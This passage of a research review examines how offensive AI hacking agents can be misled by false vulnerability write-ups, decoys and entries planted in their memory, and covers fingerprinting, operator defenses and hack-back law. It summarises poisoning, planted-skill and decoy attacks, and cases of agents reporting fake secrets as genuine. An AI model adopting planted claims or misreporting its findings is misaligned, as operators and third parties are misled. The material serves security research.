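These numbers are small, and Park and colleagues don't report how many times they ran each case. They measured what the agents planned to do, not how many challenges the agents failed as a result. Some agents might have recovered after an attack based on the false claim failed. The results show that a false write-up can change an agent's strategy, but not how much it lowers the agent's success rate.

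### Claims that nobody tested

Park and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call the Verification Boundary. Let $S$ be the material the agent can inspect, such as source code, and $K$ what the model knows from training. The level of a claim $c$ is then

$$L(c;S,K)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S \text{ can confirm or refute } c\\ 2 & \text{if } S \text{ cannot, but } K \text{ is enough to judge } c\\ 3 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

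Agents almost always rejected false claims at level 1 and adopted them at level 3. At level 2, the result depended on the model. A better model knows more, which moves some claims from level 3 to level 2, as happened with Redis, but it doesn't give the agent any new evidence.

This is a sensible description, but the results support it less strongly than they seem to. The researchers assigned levels to the real vulnerabilities partly based on which claims the model had adopted, so the 100 percent rate at level 3 partly follows from how the level was defined. Assigning the levels first and then predicting the outcomes would have been a better test.

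A claim's level can also change with what the agent reads. One challenge used a false claim about SQLite, a common database program. All three companies' models adopted the claim in the comparison, but the agent in the end-to-end test rejected it after coming across code that contradicted it. The researchers still list the claim as level 3 in a later experiment.

Park and colleagues report that no agent tried probing the running software or checking its exact version. The agents rejected false claims only after reading code or by relying on what the model already knew. Some of the claims look easy to test. One concerned how glibc, a standard Linux library, handles internet addresses written in hexadecimal, and the agent adopted it even in the end-to-end test. An agent with a command line could check that behavior in seconds, although the target might use a different version of the library.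 Level 3 therefore includes claims that the agents could have tested but didn't, as well as claims they had no means of testing.

Newer agents may do better because they interact with their targets a great deal. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao et al., 2026) analyzed 1,435 attempts at CTF challenges by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Reconnaissance took up 52 percent of the agents' steps, and probing a live service was its most common form, at 27 percent. Depending on the benchmark, 62 to 87 percent of recovered flags came with evidence that the agent had exploited the target.

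Those attempts involved no false write-ups, so they don't show whether the agents would test a claim they had read. But an agent that tries a bad method will find out that it fails. False claims that an attack is impossible are likely to be the hardest for an agent to correct by experience, because an agent that believes one won't try the attack and discover that it works.

### Defenses and their limits

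The most effective defense that Park and colleagues tested was telling the agent to separate claims it could verify from claims about running software that it could not. Across five challenges, adoption of the false claim fell from 100 percent to zero or nearly zero because the agent went back to the source code. When an agent has no source code to check, the instruction can make it more cautious but can't reveal the right answer.

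Retrieving several sources also reduced adoption substantially when at least one of them was correct, but it didn't help when the false write-up had no competition. Salesforce's tests of general search agents suggest that competing sources reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. About 80 percent of queries returned the planted answer in controlled tests, and nearly one in four still did when the agents searched among more than 100,000 clean documents.

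Park and colleagues recommend combining these measures. Agents should give less weight to claims that only one source supports, and they should send a plan to a person before acting on it if it depends on a claim they can't check. Restricting agents to well-established sources would be safer still, but they would then know little about new vulnerabilities, where they most need outside help.

The researchers tested only one agent design and did not test attackers who adapt to the defenses, for example by publishing several false write-ups that agree with one another. The instruction's success is a drawback for network defenders, because the operator of an offensive agent can add it to the agent's prompt as easily as an honest tester can.

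### What persists

Park and colleagues call their attack persistent because the public write-up stays online and can mislead one agent after another. They did not test whether an agent copies the false claim into its own notes and acts on it in a later session. In the end-to-end tests, they put the write-up in the store themselves, so the experiments cover recall and action but not the writing stage of a memory injection.

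Some agents save what they look up. Liu and colleagues' KryptoPilot searches the web, research archives and GitHub when it lacks information. It stores each important document in a permanent workspace, has a model write a summary, and indexes both so it can reuse them without rereading the whole document. *FORGE* also accumulates knowledge from one vulnerability assessment to the next. If such a system stored a false write-up, the saved copy and summary would remain after somebody corrected or deleted the public page.

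A saved claim about a new vulnerability could also be more useful to a defender than a note about the defender's own servers, because a new flaw in a popular product exists on many networks and the agent has few or no genuine records about it yet.

That advantage may not last long. React2Shell, one of the seven recent vulnerabilities in the table, became public on December 3, 2025. Baines reports in *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub* that the first exploits were almost all useless AI-generated code. On the afternoon of December 4, a researcher published one that worked, and many others built on it. By noon on December 10, the security company VulnCheck had approved 128 exploits on GitHub and blocked another 127. A false write-up would have had to compete with good information within about a day. Less famous flaws attract less attention, so a false claim about one might go unchallenged for longer.

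An agent also has to find the false write-up. Park and colleagues used a private copy of the store to keep their false claims away from the public, so they did not test whether an agent would find them on the open web. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) studies planted web pages and also assumes that the search engine returns at least one.

### Students, testers and defensive tools

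Mantis responds only after a visitor breaks into a decoy, so most honest users never see its hidden text. A public write-up reaches intruders' agents that the defender would never otherwise encounter, but it also reaches anyone else who looks up the same vulnerability.

An authorized tester's agent might read a false claim that a safeguard makes a flaw harmless, and leave the flaw out of its report. The client would then have no reason to fix the flaw, which an intruder who hadn't read the claim could still exploit. The 11 false claims in *Poisoned Playbooks* about real vulnerabilities all appear to describe safeguards of this kind. Publishing such claims to protect one network could leave others more exposed.

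False exploits already cause trouble for defenders, even when nobody intends it. In *The PoC Pollution Problem*, h0wdy and hrbrmstr (2025) describe how broken AI-written exploits mislead people who write rules for detecting attacks. A rule based on the wrong web address can miss the real attack and flag harmless traffic instead. While researching a flaw in Cisco software, h0wdy found public exploits that targeted a different address from the one in the original report. Colleagues at VulnCheck helped clear up the confusion, which could otherwise have wasted a day's work. h0wdy and hrbrmstr advise checking several independent sources and running an exploit against a test system before writing a rule. *Poisoned Playbooks* suggests much the same remedies for agents.

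The next day, h0wdy found an attempted attack in captured traffic that could not have worked because it used the wrong address and the wrong kind of commands. The sender had apparently not tested the exploit. Bad public information may therefore waste some attackers' time too, though this is a single case and the source of the exploit is unknown.

Automated defenses have the same exposure. *AuthRank* (2025) covers systems in which language models extract details, such as hostile addresses, from public attack reports for other security software to use. Anyone can add false reports to open feeds, so *AuthRank* proposes scoring each source's credibility. In *Oracle Poisoning* (2026), Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues attacked a database that agents consult for information about a large body of software. The agents reasoned correctly from the false data and reached false conclusions.

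Beginners face a more direct danger, because they may run what they download. Securelist's *From cheats to exploits* describes GitHub pages that offered exploits for recent vulnerabilities but installed Webrat, a program that steals data and can spy through the victim's webcam. The pages had detailed, apparently machine-written descriptions of each flaw. An experienced researcher would open such a file only on an isolated machine, so Securelist concludes that the criminals were targeting students and people new to the field.

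## Whether a defended network could seed an offensive agent's memory

No one appears to have published an end-to-end demonstration of seeding. Such a demonstration would have to show an offensive agent reading something on a defended network, saving an entry from it during its normal work, and acting on that entry in a later engagement. Researchers have demonstrated some of these steps on offensive agents and the full sequence on ordinary agents.

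### The closest published results

*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 open-source harnesses for offensive agents from the position of a target trying to hack its attacker back. Nine of the 12 keep memory between sessions. The researchers planted a lasting entry in one of them, RedAmon, as a skill. RedAmon included the skill's description in every later request to the model and added the full text to the agent's instructions whenever the model identified it as relevant. Restarting or rebuilding the software did not remove the skill.

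However, the researchers sent this skill directly to the service that stores skills, rather than having the agent save it from something it read. They could do this because they could already run commands in the container where RedAmon's tools ran. They describe getting such access with a decoy that offers a program for opening encrypted password files. The program has a deliberate flaw that lets the decoy's owner run commands on the machine that uses it. In tests of this decoy and two similar ones, with six models and re-creations of ten of the harnesses, agents downloaded and ran the program in 97.8 percent of runs.

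A defender with this much access has little need to use the agent's memory. Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues point out that they could have stayed in RedAmon more reliably by altering its code. They call a planted memory or skill "soft persistence" because it works only if the model follows it.

Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, accidentally found something closer to seeding. They were testing a defense against ARTEX, a harness that criminals and spies used in real intrusions in 2026. The defense plants decoys in a web application and, once a visitor reveals itself as an attacker, sends all its later requests to an isolated copy of the application. ARTEX compromised none of the real applications that had the defense.

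The researchers ran all their attacks from one ARTEX installation, whose database of discovered systems did not separate records by task. ARTEX's tools returned records from other tasks in 147 of 176 runs, and in 22 runs some of the records came from an earlier attack on the same vulnerability. These records could include credentials and notes on how ARTEX had found something, so they may also have included decoy addresses and fake passwords. ARTEX reported a fake secret planted by the defenders as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs against defended applications, and in 20 of those 30 it had not managed to exploit anything.

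An offensive agent therefore saved material from its targets and recalled it during other tasks, with no special effort by the defender. Roh and colleagues did not establish whether the old records changed what ARTEX did, or whether they helped or misled it. The tests also made recall easier than it would be in practice, because ARTEX looks up records by host and the researchers reused the same addresses for different applications. An intruder who moves from one company to another encounters new addresses and might never retrieve the old records.

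Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, tested the whole chain from planted text to later action using only content the agent read, but their agents were doing ordinary web tasks. When memory kept text word for word, the planted instruction took effect in about 77 percent of later rounds. When the agent first distilled its experience into lessons, the figure fell to between 3 and 15 percent. Their tests on a retrieval store exposed the agent to hostile pages for 300 rounds and left about 240 copies of the text in memory. A defender can't count on an offensive agent making 300 visits, and *When Agents Remember Too Much* objects that an attack needing hundreds of copies would fail on any memory system that removes duplicates.

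*Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) also describes a precedent that involves no language model. The system, ranDecepter, isolates ransomware and makes it store fabricated encryption keys for many invented victims. The false records use up the criminals' storage and analysis time but don't redirect them.

### What the defender controls at each stage

*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) describes an attacker in much the same position as a network defender. This attacker can't edit the agent's memory or force the agent to recall anything, so the agent's ordinary work has to carry the planted content through all four stages.

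The defender has most influence over what is written to the agent's memory, because it controls the network's files, server replies and error messages, as well as the apparent result of an attempted exploit. But the agent has to notice the planted material first. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes a small model that ignored every decoy on a test server because it had found a real leaked key, and copied the protected records in six requests. In a later experiment, Ghifiardi replaced the leaked key with a fake one, which another small model used in 19 of 20 sessions. Bait works better in a place where the intruder has to look than beside a real weakness.

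After that, storage depends on whether the harness saves every result or lets the model choose, and on how the text is worded. On Claude Code, Huang and colleagues got 83.0 percent of planted rules stored when they wrote them in the first person, but only 48.1 percent when they used an impersonal style, which is the style of most server output.

Once the agent leaves, the defender cannot preserve the entry. The agent may condense or replace it, and the operator may wipe the memory. Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues advise resetting, after every operation, the containers where an agent's tools run, but found that few harnesses enforce or even suggest this. Such a reset would not remove an entry that the harness stores outside those containers.

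The subject the defender chooses for a note affects how likely the agent is to recall it. A note about one company's servers is unlikely to come up when the agent works elsewhere, while genuine notes about a common product may be retrieved instead of the defender's. Whether the agent acts on a note it recalls depends on its model, its current task and the operator's instructions, none of which the defender sets.

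### Four kinds of entry

The results for one kind of planted memory entry don't carry over to another. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) found that stored instructions, missing details and corrupted facts expose different weaknesses in agents. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) similarly divides planted items into instructions to do something extra, values that contradict what the user said, and values that fill a gap in what the agent knows. In a simulated office, it follows each item with a relevant request 1 to 40 sessions later.

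A defender has four main options. The table gives a judgment about each, since nobody has measured them side by side on offensive agents.

| Planted entry | How long it might last | Where it could take effect | Risk to other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact about the target | Until the agent checks it | Mostly on the same network | Low, unless it names somebody else's system |
| False lesson about a technique | Until experience contradicts it, if it ever does | On any target where the technique applies | Moderate to high |
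| Marked credential | Until the agent tries it and fails, or the defender withdraws it | On the service the defender is watching | Low |
| Standing instruction | Until the model or the operator notices it | Wherever its conditions apply | High |

A false fact about the target, such as a wrong location for its backups, usually fills a gap in what the agent knows. It is mainly useful against an intruder who comes back. The defender's own staff have to know it is false, or they could rely on it during an outage.

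A false lesson about a technique could affect the agent's later attacks on other networks. If a decoy makes an effective technique appear to fail, the lesson could last because the agent may never retry the technique. This is also safer for the public than making a useless technique appear to succeed, which encourages the agent to attack someone else to repeat the success.

A marked credential is a fake password or key that no legitimate user needs, so any attempt to use it raises an alarm. Agents have a practical reason to save credentials exactly, and GTG-10007's agents kept the ones they harvested. Unlike the other entries, a marked credential can alert the defender that somebody has kept it. The harness may alter it, though. Hermes Agent, for example, replaces the middle of key-shaped strings before the model reads them, so the agent might save a shortened version that doesn't work. The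 decoy account also has to appear to work, or an agent that tests the password immediately has little reason to keep it.

A standing instruction would have the greatest effect if it worked, because it could direct the agent's actions on every later target, but it is also the easiest to detect. Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues consider the hidden instructions that Mantis used in 2024 mostly ineffective against modern models. An agent that recognizes such an instruction may instead save a warning for its operator.

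### A worked example

Suppose a defender sets up a decoy to teach an intruder's agent that a certain technique is not worth trying. The probabilities below are invented. The four-stage formula assumes that the agent reads the planted material, so this example adds the probability that it does.

| Stage | Invented chance, given the stages before | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the planted material | 50% | 50% |
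| The agent or harness writes an entry from it | 40% | 20% |
| The entry survives until the next engagement | 70% | 14% |
| The agent recalls it during that engagement | 30% | 4.2% |
| The agent acts on it | 25% | 1.05% |

$$0.50\times0.40\times0.70\times0.30\times0.25=0.0105$$

The entry affects the next engagement only about once in 95 attempts, even though none of the five chances is tiny. In MPBench, Hermes Agent stored and later followed invented past successes far more often, about 26 percent of the time. But the agent always received the planted text, and the later request always concerned the same subject.

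The operator's habits can change the result more than anything the defender does. In the next table, the operator's review removes 60 percent of planted entries, and an occasional reset wipes the memory after a random half of engagements.

| Operator's practice | Stage affected | Chance of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| One shared memory, no review, no reset | None | 1.05% |
| Review of saved entries | Survival falls from 70% to 28% | 0.42% |
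| Occasional reset | Survival falls from 70% to 35% | 0.53% |
| Review and occasional reset | Survival falls from 70% to 14% | 0.21% |
| Reset after every engagement | Survival falls to zero | 0% |
| Separate memory for each target, next engagement elsewhere | Recall falls to zero | 0% |
| Separate memory for each target, agent returns to the same network | Recall rises from 30% to 80% | 2.8% |

Separate memories therefore fully protect the operator's other engagements, but they may leave the agent more exposed when it returns, because fewer unrelated notes compete with the planted one. Separate memories are no disadvantage to a defender who only wants to mislead a returning intruder.

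It is tempting to make up for a low chance by planting many decoys. If ten decoys were independent trials, the chance that at least one took effect would be

$$1-(1-0.0105)^{10}\approx 0.10$$

and a hundred decoys would raise it to about 65 percent. But one agent meets all the decoys, with the same model, memory settings and operator. Suppose the 30 percent for recall really means that 30 percent of operators share memory between targets, and their agents always recall the entry, while everyone else's never do. Suppose also that a quarter of agents, in both groups, always act on such an entry and the rest never do. A single decoy still has a 1.05 percent chance on average. However, only 7.5 percent of agents (30 percent times 25 percent) can be affected at all, and for those the chance per decoy is 14 percent. Ten decoys then give

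$$0.075\times\left(1-(1-0.14)^{10}\right)\approx 0.058$$

or 5.8 percent, and no number of decoys can exceed 7.5 percent. Even this is generous, because it still treats reading, writing and survival as independent from one decoy to the next. An agent that recognizes one trap may become suspicious of the others, and a memory system that removes duplicates would keep only one copy of a repeated claim.

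### Identifying the attacker's model and harness

A defender who knew which model and harness were attacking could estimate these chances better. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that identify both from the agent's behavior.

One decoy offers deployment keys for a set of electrical substations. To get them, the agent must state which model it is running on and write several short documents, such as a risk assessment. The Shibboleth software takes the first believable model name the agent gives, ignoring placeholders and retired models that agents often claim to be. If the agent gives no believable name, the software compares its writing with samples from known models. Across 15 models and two decoys, the combined method identified the right model in 90 to 92 percent of runs.

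Most of that accuracy came from agents giving their real names. Writing style alone identified the model in only 36 to 54 percent of runs. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the rate of correct declarations fell from 95 to 8 percent. The combined method also failed, because it accepts any valid name. Writing style still identified the model in 77 percent of those runs, so a defender who suspected a lie would do better to ignore the stated name.

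Harnesses needed a different kind of decoy, because they have little effect on how an agent writes. The researchers' decoy leaks three fake credentials in different formats. Hermes Agent and OpenClaw each hide a different pair of formats from the model, while OpenCode and Claude Code hide none, so which credential the agent sends back, and whether it is complete, helps identify the harness. The decoy also delays one reply by 150 seconds to see when the harness times out, and checks whether several requests arrive together or one at a time. These signs identified the right harness in 92 percent of runs, but there were only these four to choose from, although the rules can also recognize some others.

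The main benefit for seeding would be that a defender could install the same harness and model in a laboratory and test which entries the agent tends to store. Earlier tests found large differences between models and between harnesses, so this could rule out many hopeless attempts. The defender might also decide from the results to give up on memory and rely on a marked credential in a format that the harness leaves intact.

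But a defender can't tell the operator's settings from the model's name. The operator may have turned memory off, written stricter instructions or given each target a separate store. The defender also doesn't know which notes are already in memory, and those affect what the agent stores and recalls.

The defender also cannot see whether the agent stored the entry. The memory is on the operator's machine, and the defender sees only incoming requests and the commands run on the defended network. An agent that has saved a false note can behave the same for the rest of the session as one that ignored it. If the defender sees nothing afterwards, the entry may have been lost, may be stored but not yet used, or may have affected the agent on a network the defender cannot see.

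If a marked credential turns up in a new session weeks later, it could have been kept in the agent's memory, a file of stolen passwords or the operator's own notes. To find out where, the defender would need to get into the operator's systems or happen to find them exposed, as Hunt.io and Unit 42 did. In practice, a defender who seeds an entry can't measure how often it works, correct it or take it back.

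### What operators can do about it

An operator can defeat a planted entry without recognizing it. Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues recommend sharing as little memory as possible between operations. They think a person can reasonably approve each new skill, because agents rarely create them, but that memory writes are too frequent to approve individually. They know of no automated check that can reliably replace a person. Memory zones would be a compromise that keeps the target's claims away from the processes that take actions.

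Telling the agent to be careful is less dependable. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) tested general warnings about stored notes, permission for the agent to edit suspicious ones, and labels marking memory as untrusted. The model reads all of these as text alongside the planted instruction, so whether they work depends on which text it follows. Operators can also brief agents to expect decoys, as Cordeiro and colleagues did with Rouxii. They can also keep real secrets where the agent's tools can't reach them, which protected Strix when Wang and colleagues tested AgentTrap.

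Simple consistency checks may be more effective against false facts. In one of Roh and colleagues' runs, ARTEX noticed that a page returned the same secret even when queried about a closed port, and concluded that the page could not be trusted. But in five of the ten runs where ARTEX called something a decoy or trap in its report, it still presented another planted value as genuine.

These precautions have drawbacks for the operator. An agent that forgets each target can't reuse what it learned there, and one that checks every note works more slowly. If operators came to expect seeding, some might take these precautions even on networks that had planted nothing. That would help defenders, though this benefit is speculative, and authorized testers would face the same drawbacks.

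### Entries that reach somebody else

A decoy affects an intruder on the defender's own network, where the defender can watch the decoy and switch it off, but an entry seeded in an agent's memory might take effect anywhere. The safest entries make the agent stop or reveal itself. For example, a false entry that a technique is useless leads the agent to try less, and a marked credential leads it to contact a service the defender runs, which alerts the defender.

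An entry that sends the agent to another target is much harder to justify. The target's owner may have had nothing to do with the original attack and has no warning of the next one. Even a target that belongs to the defender can become dangerous later, because companies regularly give up rented cloud addresses and the provider then assigns them to other customers. An entry saved today could direct an attack at one of those customers next year.

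The defender might also redirect an agent without meaning to. If an agent's findings widen its list of targets, as GTG-10007's did, a false report of a vulnerable product might send the agent to other people's networks. A false lesson that a technique works might do the same, even though it doesn't identify a target.

A company can warn the authorized testers it hires about its decoys, but their agent may still save what it reads and use it when testing the next client's network. A false lesson could then cause the agent to miss a real flaw there, as a false public write-up could.

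Legitimate software can also use a decoy. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but found a fake one on the server, used that instead, and lost its access. Ghifiardi ran this test only once, with a very small model, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen, but it does undermine the usual assumption that only an intruder would touch a decoy. Ghifiardi recommends temporary penalties, such as the 15-minute block in the experiment, whereas a seeded memory has no such time limit.

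Shared memory can spread any of these mistakes. ARTEX returned records from one task during another without anyone asking it to combine them. If a testing company ran one such installation for all its clients, a false fact from the first client's decoys could end up in the second client's assessment. Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues could attach their skill to any user's account on RedAmon and read every user's conversation records. An entry planted in one person's agent may therefore reach that person's colleagues, even if they never touched the defended network.

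### The law on counterattack

The main computer crime law in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030). It prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. It also prohibits knowingly transmitting "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causing damage to a protected computer without authorization. A protected computer is, in practice, almost any computer connected to the internet, and can be abroad. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity or availability of data. The Act exempts lawfully authorized work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but has no exception for victims who retaliate.

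A false document or marked credential on the defender's own server probably doesn't break this law, since the defender never enters the intruder's computer. Making an agent run a program that gives the defender access to the operator's machine very likely does, because the machine's owner never authorized that access. It doesn't matter if the owner is a criminal, and the machine may belong to another victim whose server the intruder has taken over.

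A seeded entry falls between these cases. Unlike in a break-in, the agent comes to the defender and does the copying. However, the Act covers the transmission of information as well as code, and a prosecutor could argue that text written to corrupt an agent's memory impairs the integrity of the data there. The outcome would depend largely on what the defender intended and whether a court accepted that a false note amounts to damage. No court seems to have decided the question.

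An instruction to attack somebody else would be far riskier. Section 2 of the same title treats a person who willfully causes an act as the principal offender if doing it directly would have been a crime. A defender who deliberately used an intruder's agent to break into a third company could therefore face much the same charge as one who broke in personally.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 made a similar distinction. It authorized companies to take defensive measures on their own systems, but excluded measures that destroy, substantially harm or give unauthorized access to systems belonging to others. Lawfare likewise distinguishes lawful defense on an organization's own network from "hack back", which typically involves acting on someone else's.

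Recent US policy is looser, but only for selected companies. On August 12, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum directing the government to authorize vetted private companies to carry out surveillance and disruptive operations against suspected foreign criminal hacking groups. The companies would work under federal oversight, according to Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026). Suffering an intrusion would not by itself qualify a company. Because the program targets criminal groups, it may not cover foreign intelligence services, which ran several of the intrusions that used agents with memory. Larson (2026), in *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals*, wrote that the memorandum gave few details.

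Governments that counterattack also have obligations to other states. The usual reference is the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments often rely on them. Under the articles, a state is responsible for its own agencies and for private groups that act on its instructions or under its direction or control. If a company hacked foreign groups on Washington's instructions, the United States could therefore be responsible for the hacking.

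Under the articles, a state injured by an unlawful act may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful. It may take them only against the state responsible and only to make that state meet its obligations. They must be proportionate and must not involve the use of force. Before taking them, the injured state should normally call on the other state to comply. If the intruders are criminals with no link to a government, the state they work from may not be responsible for the attack.

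Seeding fits these rules poorly. A countermeasure doesn't excuse harm to a third country, and the defender can't be sure where a seeded entry will take effect. The articles also require that countermeasures, as far as possible, allow the suspended obligations to be resumed. A government can end most countermeasures by stopping what it is doing, but it can't delete a seeded entry from a foreign operator's machine. A marked credential avoids most of these difficulties because it acts only on the defender's own network.

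### The case for and against active defense

Supporters of active defense argue that victims bear most of the risk but have little power to respond. Cooley notes that private companies hold most of the world's online infrastructure, while the law has barred them from striking back. In July 2026, Senator Mike Lee introduced a bill to let the president issue letters of marque, the licenses that once allowed private ships to attack an enemy's vessels. *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026), from Lee's office, presents the bill as a way to deter and disrupt foreign operations against the United States. The idea has come up repeatedly since 2013, according to Lawfare.

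Critics worry mostly about harming the wrong people. Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits* reports warnings that broad permission could harm existing victims again and disrupt police investigations. Gizmodo points to the difficulty of identifying attackers and the risk of crossfire between governments and private groups. Five months before the August memorandum, White House adviser Thomas Lind was still rejecting the policy. "We're not interested in fighting pirates with pirates," he said in March 2026, according to The Record.

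A defender who seeds an agent's memory doesn't need to identify the intruder, because the text reaches only an agent that has already entered the network and read it. In that respect, seeding is more selective than attacking a server that investigators believe, perhaps wrongly, belongs to the intruder.

Seeding an agent's memory carries a greater risk of collateral damage than hacking back, though. Someone who hacks back can inspect the machine first and stop if it belongs to a hospital, but a defender who seeds an entry must decide in advance, without knowing the agent's next target. This is a strong reason to seed only entries that are harmless wherever the agent uses them, and a marked credential comes closest to that.

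Even then, fixing the weakness that let the agent in may help more. In Ghifiardi's main experiment, the agent copied the protected records in all 20 sessions when the server leaked a real key. Closing the leak reduced that to zero, so adding the fake key couldn't reduce it further. But the fake key let the defender identify and block the agent in 19 of 20 sessions, which closing the leak alone could not do.
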